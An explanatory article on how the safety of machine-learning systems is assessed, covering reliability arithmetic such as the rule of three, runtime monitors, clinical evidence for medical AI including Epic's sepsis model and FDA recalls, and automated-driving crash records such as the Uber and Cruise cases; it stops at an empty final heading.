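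Proofs are more useful when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. A popular test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, whose networks take a few quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. An engineer can state which advice is acceptable in a given range of situations. One group used such proofs to investigate whether near mid-air collisions were possible when sensor errors and pilot delay were taken into account. Engineers have no comparable way to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

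### Why average accuracy is not a failure rate

Proofs cover so little of what a camera might see that engineers depend heavily on measured accuracy. To use that accuracy in a safety assessment, they have to convert errors per image into failures of the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this for an airfield sign detector. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of 12 images, so the pilot gets no alert if the detector misses it in seven or more. Under the safety assessment, this may happen in at most two of every 10,000 taxi runs.

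If every image is an independent trial with the same chance p of a miss, the chance of seven or more misses is

Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. At p = 0.124 the result is two in 10,000, exactly the permitted rate. The paper sets a stricter limit of 0.1, which gives about one failure in 20,000 runs. A detector that misses one image in ten therefore appears to be good enough.

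But successive images of the same scene are not independent. If low sun blinds the camera on one taxi run in ten, and the detector misses all 12 images on those runs but makes no mistakes on the others, it still misses only 10% of images. Yet it fails on one run in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. The paper acknowledges this. It uses the independence assumption only to set the requirement, and says that engineers must verify the component on realistic, related images. Without that check, they can infer little from the per-image figure about how often the pilot will miss an alert.

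Different sensors can also fail for the same reason. A second camera doesn't help if low sun blinds both, however well each performs on average.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect the consequences of errors. If one image in 1,000 shows a person on the track, a detector that never reports anyone is 99.9% accurate. A miss at ten metres lowers accuracy as much as a miss at 90 metres, although only the first leaves no time to brake. The permitted failure rate depends on the consequences of a failure. Because pilots are already watching for the signs themselves, the assessment classes a missing or false alert as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is a million times stricter.

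### The rule of three

A long test with no failures is encouraging, but it can't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose that a system has the same unknown chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

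p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The true rate may well be much lower, but the test can't rule out 0.3%.

According to the same paper, engineers would need at least 26,393 independent images to measure the sign detector's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of a larger discrepancy. Even if the detector made no mistakes on those images, the upper bound on its error rate would be about one in 8,800 images. Frames from a single video would not count as that many independent images.

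For a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, each hour counts as a trial. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives n = 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. One aircraft flying without a break would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The same arithmetic limits what road mileage can show about automated cars.

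The result would apply only to the version that flew, on a similar mix of routes and weather. If the developers retrained the network, they would need a reason to believe that the earlier flight hours were still evidence about the new version. A simulator can supply billions of hours more quickly, but the bound then applies to failures in the simulation and doesn't account for conditions its designers left out.

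Conventional software has the same shortage of test hours, but development controls make up for it. Those controls are weaker for learned components, so the shortage matters more for them.

### Redundancy, monitors and restricted conditions

Redundancy can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If a catastrophe requires two independent channels to fail in the same hour, each can fail about three times in 100,000 hours, because the square of that rate is roughly one in a billion. By the rule of three, about 95,000 hours without a failure on each channel would support that rate, and a manufacturer could realistically fly that many.

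The weak point is the assumption that the two channels fail independently. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, they will fail together about 1.6 times in a million hours, which is 1,600 times the acceptable rate. Proving by testing alone that joint failures are rare enough would again take 3 billion hours. Engineers instead have to use the design to argue that the channels are independent, for example by pointing to sensors that work on different physical principles. Tambon and colleagues describe systems in which several networks vote, as well as research on how much mixing designs helps. Even in such systems, networks trained on the same images can share the same gaps.

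A runtime monitor watches a component as it runs and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. It may check whether the input resembles the training data or whether the output is physically plausible. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies such monitors to camera-based aircraft landing. In the Simplex approach, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a more capable one when a safety check fails. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reports a version that makes more use of the learned component's output while keeping the safety properties of an earlier design.

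Some researchers in Tambon's review argue that only the monitor and fallback would then need certification. This works if they are easier to certify than the network and the monitor catches nearly every dangerous error. If a component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the monitor can miss no more than one such error in a million to reach the one-in-a-billion target. There might be a strong argument that a simple rule about distance or speed is that reliable, but a learned detector of unfamiliar images has the same testing problem as the component it monitors. A stricter monitor also produces more false alarms, which stop the system from doing its job.

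Restricting the operating conditions reduces the number of situations that tests and monitors must cover. But Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts can rarely describe those conditions completely. Experts can list acceptable ranges for landing speed and visibility, but the safe speed may depend on the visibility, and separate ranges allow combinations that nobody has examined.

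Their method builds the boundary from recorded conditions. Each recorded point xᵢ gets a score αᵢ(x) that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores for a new condition x as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

so that a condition close to any recorded point scores highly. It counts as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which engineers set according to how many genuine cases they are willing to reject. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the area around nearby points until it no longer does.

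The procedure gives the same answer every time and doesn't require another neural network. But it can only use quantities that someone chose to record, and recording a condition doesn't prove that the component handles it correctly. Engineers still have to test inside the boundary and provide a safe response for when the system crosses it. A car can often respond to unexpected fog by pulling over, but an aircraft needs a different response because it still has to land.

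## Recorded failures and clinical evidence in medicine

Hospitals already use machine learning on patients and record what happens to them afterwards. Medical researchers can therefore study whether the technology leaves patients better off, which engineers can't determine in a simulator.

The route from an accurate model to a healthier patient has five stages. Developers first run an internal test, using data from the same place as the training data but held back from training. External validation then tests the model on data from a place or time not represented in its training data. Next, clinicians use the model, its output changes the treatment they give, and that change improves the patient's health. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a model may correctly flag a dangerous infection but not change the treatment because the doctor has already ordered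 antibiotics.

### How many studies reach each stage

Most studies test their models only internally. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lei, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models that estimate which patients with sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, will die. It found 84 studies describing 235 models, and only 18 of the studies included an external validation.

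The usual measure of such models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who dies higher than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In internal tests, AUCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.99. The pooled AUC from external validation was a respectable 0.79, well below the best internal results. Even that may be slightly too high, because the reviewers used a study's best model when its authors had not named a main one. The studies also overlap, since 36 of the 84 used versions of the same public database of intensive-care records.

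An AI system can perform as well in external validation as in internal tests on one measure, but worse on another. In one meta-analysis of AI for detecting liver cancer, sensitivity was 84% in internal tests and 85% in external ones. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, fell from 92% to 84%. False alarms therefore doubled, from 8 to 16 in every 100 people without cancer, although the external specificity could be anywhere from 72% to 91%.

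Few studies of clinical AI measure its effects on patients. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies of software that predicts a diagnosis, a complication or a response to treatment. Sixteen included external validation, and 12 tested a system prospectively or in live use. The review gives two incompatible counts of the studies that measured effects on patients, eight in one passage and two in another.

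Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only 12 to a publication from such a trial. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was accuracy or another stand-in for health. Only three trials had a main endpoint such as death, serious illness or ability to function. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

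The search method behind these numbers undercounts trials. The team collected trial registrations from links in the FDA's own summary pages, so it would have missed any trial that the manufacturer ran later or never mentioned to the FDA. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, instead searched the literature by device name, manufacturer and institution, and found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 272 of 691 devices (39%). Evidence that the devices improve health is much rarer by either method. Lin and colleagues found patient outcomes in the FDA summaries of three devices.

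### What the pooled accuracy figures are worth

The decision support review reports a pooled AUC of 0.652, which would make these systems only modestly better than guessing but is almost certainly too low. It equals the plain average of the 58 entries in the "AUC" column of the review's results table. Ten of those entries, all from one study of bleeding risk, lie between 0.06 and 0.19. A true AUC of 0.08 would mean a model ranked patients almost perfectly backwards. The same ten models have values of 0.61 to 0.82 in a separate "AUROC" column.

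The low numbers appear to be areas under a different curve, the precision-recall curve, whose area depends on how common the outcome is. A model for a rare event can score 0.1 on that measure and still be far better than chance. Removing the ten entries raises the average to about 0.77, and also removing three similar ones from a diabetes study raises it to 0.79. The corrected average is still a poor guide to how well any one product performs, because eight of the entries are variants of one model tested on the same 459 patients and the pooled conditions range from bladder cancer to heart failure. Only 15 of the 50 studies had a low risk of bias in all four areas of the QUADAS-2 checklist.

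Cancer imaging has a much larger literature. *Artificial Intelligence Performance in Image-Based Cancer Identification* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) covers 158 reviews published by June 2024. In meta-analyses of oesophageal cancer, pooled sensitivity was 90% to 95% and specificity 80% to 94%. For breast cancer, sensitivity was 75% to 92% and specificity 83% to 91%. Lung cancer models detected most tumours, but their specificity was mostly between 65% and 80%, which means they would wrongly flag 20% to 35% of people without cancer. Reviews of brain and other nervous system cancers included classifiers with accuracies from 48% to 100%.

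Xu and colleagues rated 80% of the reviews as high quality, but of the 139 pieces of pooled evidence, they graded only 7 as high certainty, 52 as moderate and 80 as low or very low. Reviewers can search thoroughly and summarise correctly even when the studies they find are weak. The results are good enough to show that image classifiers can detect many cancers, but a hospital can't use them to predict how many extra cancers it would find or how many healthy people it would send for biopsies.

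### Reports written by AI

Language models are also used to write the reports that radiologists or pathologists would otherwise dictate. They can err by leaving out a finding or inventing one. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) searched for studies up to May 2026 and included 101. They rated none at low risk of bias, 15 at moderate risk, 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk. Only five studies were prospective or took place in real clinical work.

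Many researchers scored the generated text by its similarity to a reference report. This is a weak test of safety, because a report can match nearly every word of the reference and still leave out a tumour. Studies also rarely explained what happened when a system produced nothing usable. The reviewers had high or serious concerns about this in all 68 technical validation studies.

In the most informative comparison, which covers chest X-rays, readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that the AI had missed something in 18.5% of ratings, against 17.8% for the radiologists, and had reported something that wasn't there in 11.3%, against 9.7%. The differences are small, and radiologists make errors too. But the 8,580 ratings behind each percentage include repeated judgements of the same cases, so they provide less information than ratings of 8,580 separate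 patients would.

AI's effect on workload depends on the task. In a brain MRI study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds and improved diagnosis, with more benefit for junior radiologists. In another study, a model drafted the short conclusion at the end of a report, and radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing each draft, compared with 12.2 seconds in the ordinary process. Huang and colleagues could not pool results for any outcome because no two studies measured the same thing in a comparable way. They also excluded preprints, so the newest models may be missing.

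### Trials that follow the whole chain

A randomised trial can test all five stages together by giving some clinicians the system, having others provide care as usual, and comparing their patients. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a review that found 4,609 published studies of language models in clinical settings. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. A separate survey of 55 studies that tested such systems as interventions found mixed effects on care and no consistent time savings. More favourable evidence includes a 2026 meta-analysis in which clinicians working with a language model did better on some tasks, though with substantial uncertainty.

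Two studies of a language model in Kenyan primary care show that its errors can reach patients' final notes. In 16 clinics, reviewers checked 1,469 patient encounters and found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). Sixty-seven of these recommendations ended up in the final notes, so clinicians filtered out fewer than half. In 118 encounters, however, the system's advice fully removed a risk already present in the patient's care.

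A later trial, with 9,691 patients, randomly assigned whole groups to have the system or not. It found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, so neither the system's harmful recommendations nor its helpful ones had a detectable effect on that measure. Investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. But two weeks is too short to see the effects of a missed cancer or a badly managed chronic disease, and a trial of this size could easily miss a rare serious injury.

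### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a widely used model failing external validation is a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, a US company whose software many hospitals use for patient records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, it calculated each patient's risk score from data such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders.

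Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction tool with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the difference came from how success was defined. Epic dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the official US ones and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

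Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 6.6%. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model caught 33% of these cases, and its specificity works out at 83%. The share of alerts that were correct, known as the positive predictive value, follows from these three numbers:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In 1,000 typical stays, 66 patients would have sepsis and the model would flag 22 of them. It would also flag 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis (17%), so only 22 of its 181 alerts, or 12%, would be correct. Even if the model had flagged all 66 cases with the same specificity, 71% of its alerts would still have been false, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to 1.

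Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Part of the reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Researchers who studied 77,000 hospitalised adults point out in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that clinicians already suspect sepsis by the time they order such treatments. A rising score could therefore partly reflect the doctor's own judgement. The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, according to a comparison of nine hospitals described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

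A later meta-analysis covered 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, with 2.3 million patients. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65 and that it was one of three tools that fell below the range Epic had given. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, which is a fair objection. In 2022 the company released a second version, which uses a different learning method and can be adjusted by each hospital to its own past patients.

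*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at four US health systems on 227,091 patient encounters. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When each version's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. The second version was clearly better, but at every site most of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

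The site with the highest AUC did not have the most reliable alerts. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92, but only 1.8% of the encounters analysed involved sepsis, and 20% of flagged patients had it. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85, 6.4% of encounters involved sepsis, and 26% of flagged patients had it. A hospital choosing between models cannot tell from AUC alone how many false alarms its nurses will face.

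The model's measured accuracy also depends on the unit of counting. These percentages treat each patient's whole visit as one prediction, but the model makes a new one every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives both calculations for the second version. The AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct when counted by hospital stay, but the AUC was only 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one, when counted by individual prediction. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

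These favorable results have two further limitations. The new version cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. They also identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and cultures, so an alert that prompted those orders could help make its own prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

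The study did not measure whether patients lived longer. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

A model's performance can also decline after a good validation result. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe how false positives increased over the years in a model used across the US veterans' health service. In another long-running study, updating a model that predicts kidney injury improved its performance.

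### What device records contain

Incident records should reveal failures that studies miss, but public information about a typical AI device is already limited when the device is authorised. Lin and colleagues read the FDA's summaries for 691 devices authorised between 1995 and July 2023. Almost half of the summaries did not give the study design. Only 28% reported the results of a safety assessment, and 6% mentioned any potential risk to health, such as a false result or a user's misreading of it. Six devices had data from a randomised trial. Of the 323 summaries that gave a sample size, half reported 300 participants or fewer.

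Reporting has improved in some respects and worsened in others. The share of summaries that compared performance between groups, such as men and women, rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19% afterwards, while the share with safety assessment results fell from 37% to 13%. Manufacturers send the FDA more than it publishes, so the work may have been done even when a summary omits it. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the device can't check the unpublished evidence.

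After a device goes on sale, problems can surface as adverse-event reports or recalls. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse-event reports about 36 of the 691 devices. Of these reports, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. A recall is a formal correction or withdrawal, usually by the manufacturer. Three studies have counted recalls: the one by Lin and colleagues, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

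| Study | Devices | Recalls counted up to | Devices with a recall | Share | Recall events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, authorised by July 2023 | November 2024 | 40 | 5.8% | 113 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950, on the FDA's list in November 2024 | November 2024 | 60 | 6.3% | 182 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903, authorised by August 2024 | August 2024 | 43 | 4.8% | Not reported |

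The shares differ partly because the devices had spent different lengths of time on the market. Every device that Lin and colleagues counted had been authorised for at least 15 months. Ren and colleagues stopped counting recalls on the day they stopped adding devices, so the newest devices had almost no time to be recalled. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how long devices go without a recall. They estimate that 3.4% are recalled within a year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five.

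Counting rules have a larger effect on the number of events. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault shared by several products appears several times. One device in the list by Lin and colleagues had 27 recalls. Lee and colleagues' finding that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance is therefore a share of recall events, not devices, and a few products with many recalls can change it substantially.

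None of these figures is a failure rate for AI, because many of the devices are scanners or other machines with a learned component inside. The recall lists include a cracked probe handle, a low battery and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12% of products that combined software with hardware, but for 2% of stand-alone software. Other recalls involve software faults that could mislead a doctor, including images that might appear flipped and a program that could open another patient's scan during a comparison. One recall was for low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnosis and treatment.

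Two of the three studies linked recalls to missing clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After they adjusted for other features, devices with no information on whether a study was done had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The link is believable, but neither study can show that a clinical test would have prevented the recalls.

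### Why reports cannot give a rate of harm

A rate needs a count of harmful events and a count of uses, and the adverse-event database has neither. Manufacturers must file certain reports, while doctors and nurses can choose whether to. Nobody records how many times each device analysed a scan. The number of reports can be written as

reports = uses × rate of harm × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it

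and only the left-hand side is known. Suppose that the 30 reported injuries were a tenth of the true number, making 300. If the devices had been used a million times, that would be three injuries in every 10,000 uses. With 100 million uses, it would be three in a million. Both assumptions fit the database equally well.

People probably seldom notice the errors that matter most in diagnosis. A broken scanner is obvious, but if software fails to mark a small tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may not learn of it until a year later, and by then nobody may think of the software. Reports also seldom distinguish faults in the learned component from faults in the hardware, the data connection or the user's actions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% of the reports described actual harm. This figure does not measure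 how often the devices hurt people.

### What a low recall rate means

About 95% of authorised AI devices have never been recalled, and researchers disagree about how reassuring that is. The simplest explanation is that the devices are mostly safe. Nearly all are in the FDA's moderate-risk class, many only advise a clinician who also looks at the image, and few injuries have been reported. The reporting system does detect some problems, since Lin and colleagues found that 39% of devices with an adverse-event report had been recalled, compared with 4% of the rest.

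Abulibdeh and colleagues are less reassured. They call the recall rate a conservative measure of safety problems and stress that most devices reach the market by the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an earlier product and doesn't normally require a clinical trial. Lee and colleagues also suspect that clearance misses early failures. Their count omits software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. In one analysis of AI devices for radiology, 45% had received a new software version, and some of those updates may have fixed faults that would have led to a recall of a physical product.

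Ren and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on detection. They searched the US adverse-event database and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. If about half of the problems serious enough for a recall left no earlier record, the absence of reports is weak evidence that a device works. In some of these cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault in its own checks and recalled the product before anyone had a reason to complain. The team searched by product and company name, so they could also have missed reports filed under a different name.

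Recall counts may also rise when companies look harder for faults. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices they studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors push such companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more units and employ more people to look for faults, so a small firm could have no recalls because few hospitals use its product.

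The low rate is good evidence that obvious malfunctions are infrequent, but it shows little about missed diagnoses. Researchers found the faults in Epic's first sepsis model by comparing its scores with patients' records, including those of patients for whom it had raised no alarm. The Kenyan reviewers could put the rate of harmful advice at 7.8% because they knew how many encounters they had checked. Device regulators would need similar audits, along with counts of use, to distinguish safe products from those with unnoticed errors.

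## Crashes and safety records in automated driving

Driverless cars have a natural measure of use, miles driven, which AI medical devices lack. Operators know this figure for each car, and if they publish it, researchers can turn a list of crashes into a crash rate.

Driver assistance and driverless services need separate crash records. At SAE Levels 1 and 2, a person has to watch the road, so the record shows how well the person and the system drive together. An alert driver can correct the system's mistake before it causes a crash, but a distracted one may let a small mistake become serious. In a Level 4 service, nobody sits at the wheel, so the record reflects the automated system, the company's choice of streets and any help from remote staff. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* warns that good results for driverless taxis do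 not apply to the assistance features in private cars.

### What reviews find about testing

Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022) concluded in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* that learned systems could not fully satisfy the safety standards of the time. They pointed to gaps in training data, and noted that a learned component can create a hazard through the way people interact with it, even when it doesn't malfunction.

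The reviewers also asked when conventional code can keep a learned component within safe limits. For a friction clutch, a conventional program can cap the pressure while a learned one adjusts the clutch for comfort and wear. The reviewers saw no comparable check for planning a car's path, because a car can drive through a scene in too many acceptable ways.

Developers rely heavily on simulation because nobody can stage every driving situation on a real road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, on how simulated tests differ from real ones. A simulator that is too forgiving hides real failures and gives false confidence, while one that is unrealistic in other ways raises false alarms, so engineers waste time on faults that would never occur on a road. Studies cited in the review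 provide some evidence of both risks. Different simulators gave different results for the same driver assistance system, and only some of the failures found in simulation recurred on a physical vehicle.

About three-quarters of the 235 studies aim to narrow the gap between simulation and real driving, mostly by making the scenes, traffic or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as how closely both the simulated images and the car's behaviour match reality. A more realistic image doesn't show that the car would brake at the same moment on a real street as in simulation.

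*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests whole systems as well as perception, because some perception errors, such as missing a vehicle in the next lane, may not change how the system drives. Some of these tests use eight hand-written situations that often precede crashes, each on four routes. Engineers can use such a set to compare systems, but they can't calculate a crash rate from it without knowing how often each situation arises.

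*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, a driving system, in simulated continuous traffic. It measured about four crashes per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. The software had perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors did not cause any of the crashes. Without a matching crash rate from real roads, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from poor planning and how much from the simulator.

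### The Uber crash in Tempe

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved a self-driving car being tested with an operator at the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame.

Shortly before 10 p.m., the modified Volvo was travelling at 45 mph as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system was designed to handle. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before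 impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The perception system kept changing its classification of the woman and failed to predict where she was going. This fault stemmed from the system's design, which, according to the NTSB, "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which case they had to fix.

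Other design choices removed safeguards that could have compensated for the error. When a collision was unavoidable, the system left it to the operator to brake hard and reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed, through weak risk assessment and operator supervision. The test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and Streetsblog USA reports that, five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Investigators expected an experimental system to make mistakes, and mainly criticised Uber for not preparing for them.

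### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. The Cruise car correctly detected and tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Its perception failed after that collision, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own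 position. It therefore kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop. Exponent judged that a human driver would have done better.

The design fault was in the car's fallback response, which was to pull over. Pulling over is often sensible when something goes wrong, but it is safe only if the system can confirm that nobody is under the car. Koopman (2024) notes that the released version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, so the public has less detail about this fault than about the one in Tempe.

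Cruise failed as an organisation in its dealings with regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel described this failure in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In that day's meetings with officials, staff planned to rely on the full video to show the dragging, and they didn't mention it unprompted. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The report attributes the failure partly to the leaders' fixation on correcting news stories that said the Cruise car had caused the first collision.

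Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. Its report is better evidence of what the company knew than of whether staff meant to be open. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

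### What US crash reports record

Both cases are well documented because investigators examined them individually. For most other crashes, the main public source is a database run by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of vehicles automated above Level 1 if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA set up the database mainly to find defects that might need a recall.

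At first, companies had to report almost any physical contact, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. On 16 June 2025, NHTSA introduced minimum damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. Human drivers still fail to report over half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries, by one federal estimate. Comparing the two sets of records directly therefore makes driverless cars look less safe than they are.

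Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), show in *Rise of the machines* how much cleaning the data need. They reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then excluded cases such as crashes on private property or with a person driving, leaving 736. After reading the companies' descriptions, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 159 of these to the police.

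Even accurate crash counts cannot be used to rank companies by safety, because a company may have more crashes simply because it drives more. Of the 736 incidents, 488 involved Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, 141 involved Cruise and 53 involved Zoox, another robotaxi developer. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes serious enough to report to the police in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but their mileage rose from 9.1 million to 40 million, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo voluntarily shares the mileage needed for this calculation.

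Comparisons between automated and human driving also need comparable roads. On non-freeway streets, human drivers had 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles in the Phoenix area and 2.40 in the San Francisco area. Arizona's lower damage threshold for police reports ($300, compared with $1,000 in California) may explain part of the gap. A company operating mostly in the Phoenix area would therefore be compared with a higher human crash rate than one operating mostly in the San Francisco area.

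A crash rate must use crashes and miles from the same places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but its incidents come from several jurisdictions and its miles only from California. The paper advises caution in comparing this rate with human crash rates.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) identifies two further problems with the federal data. Companies record the operator of a driverless car differently: Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. Keeping only the entries marked "none" for 2021 to 2024 would therefore leave 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined. Whether a car was towed is also a poor measure of a crash's severity, because companies often tow lightly damaged cars that can no longer drive themselves.

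The written descriptions may favour the companies that supply them. Jang used a language model to classify the descriptions without showing it the separate data on where the vehicles were hit. Those data showed 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of descriptions but had three people read them, which may reduce this problem but can't restore facts that a company left out.

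### Waymo's rate and the human benchmark

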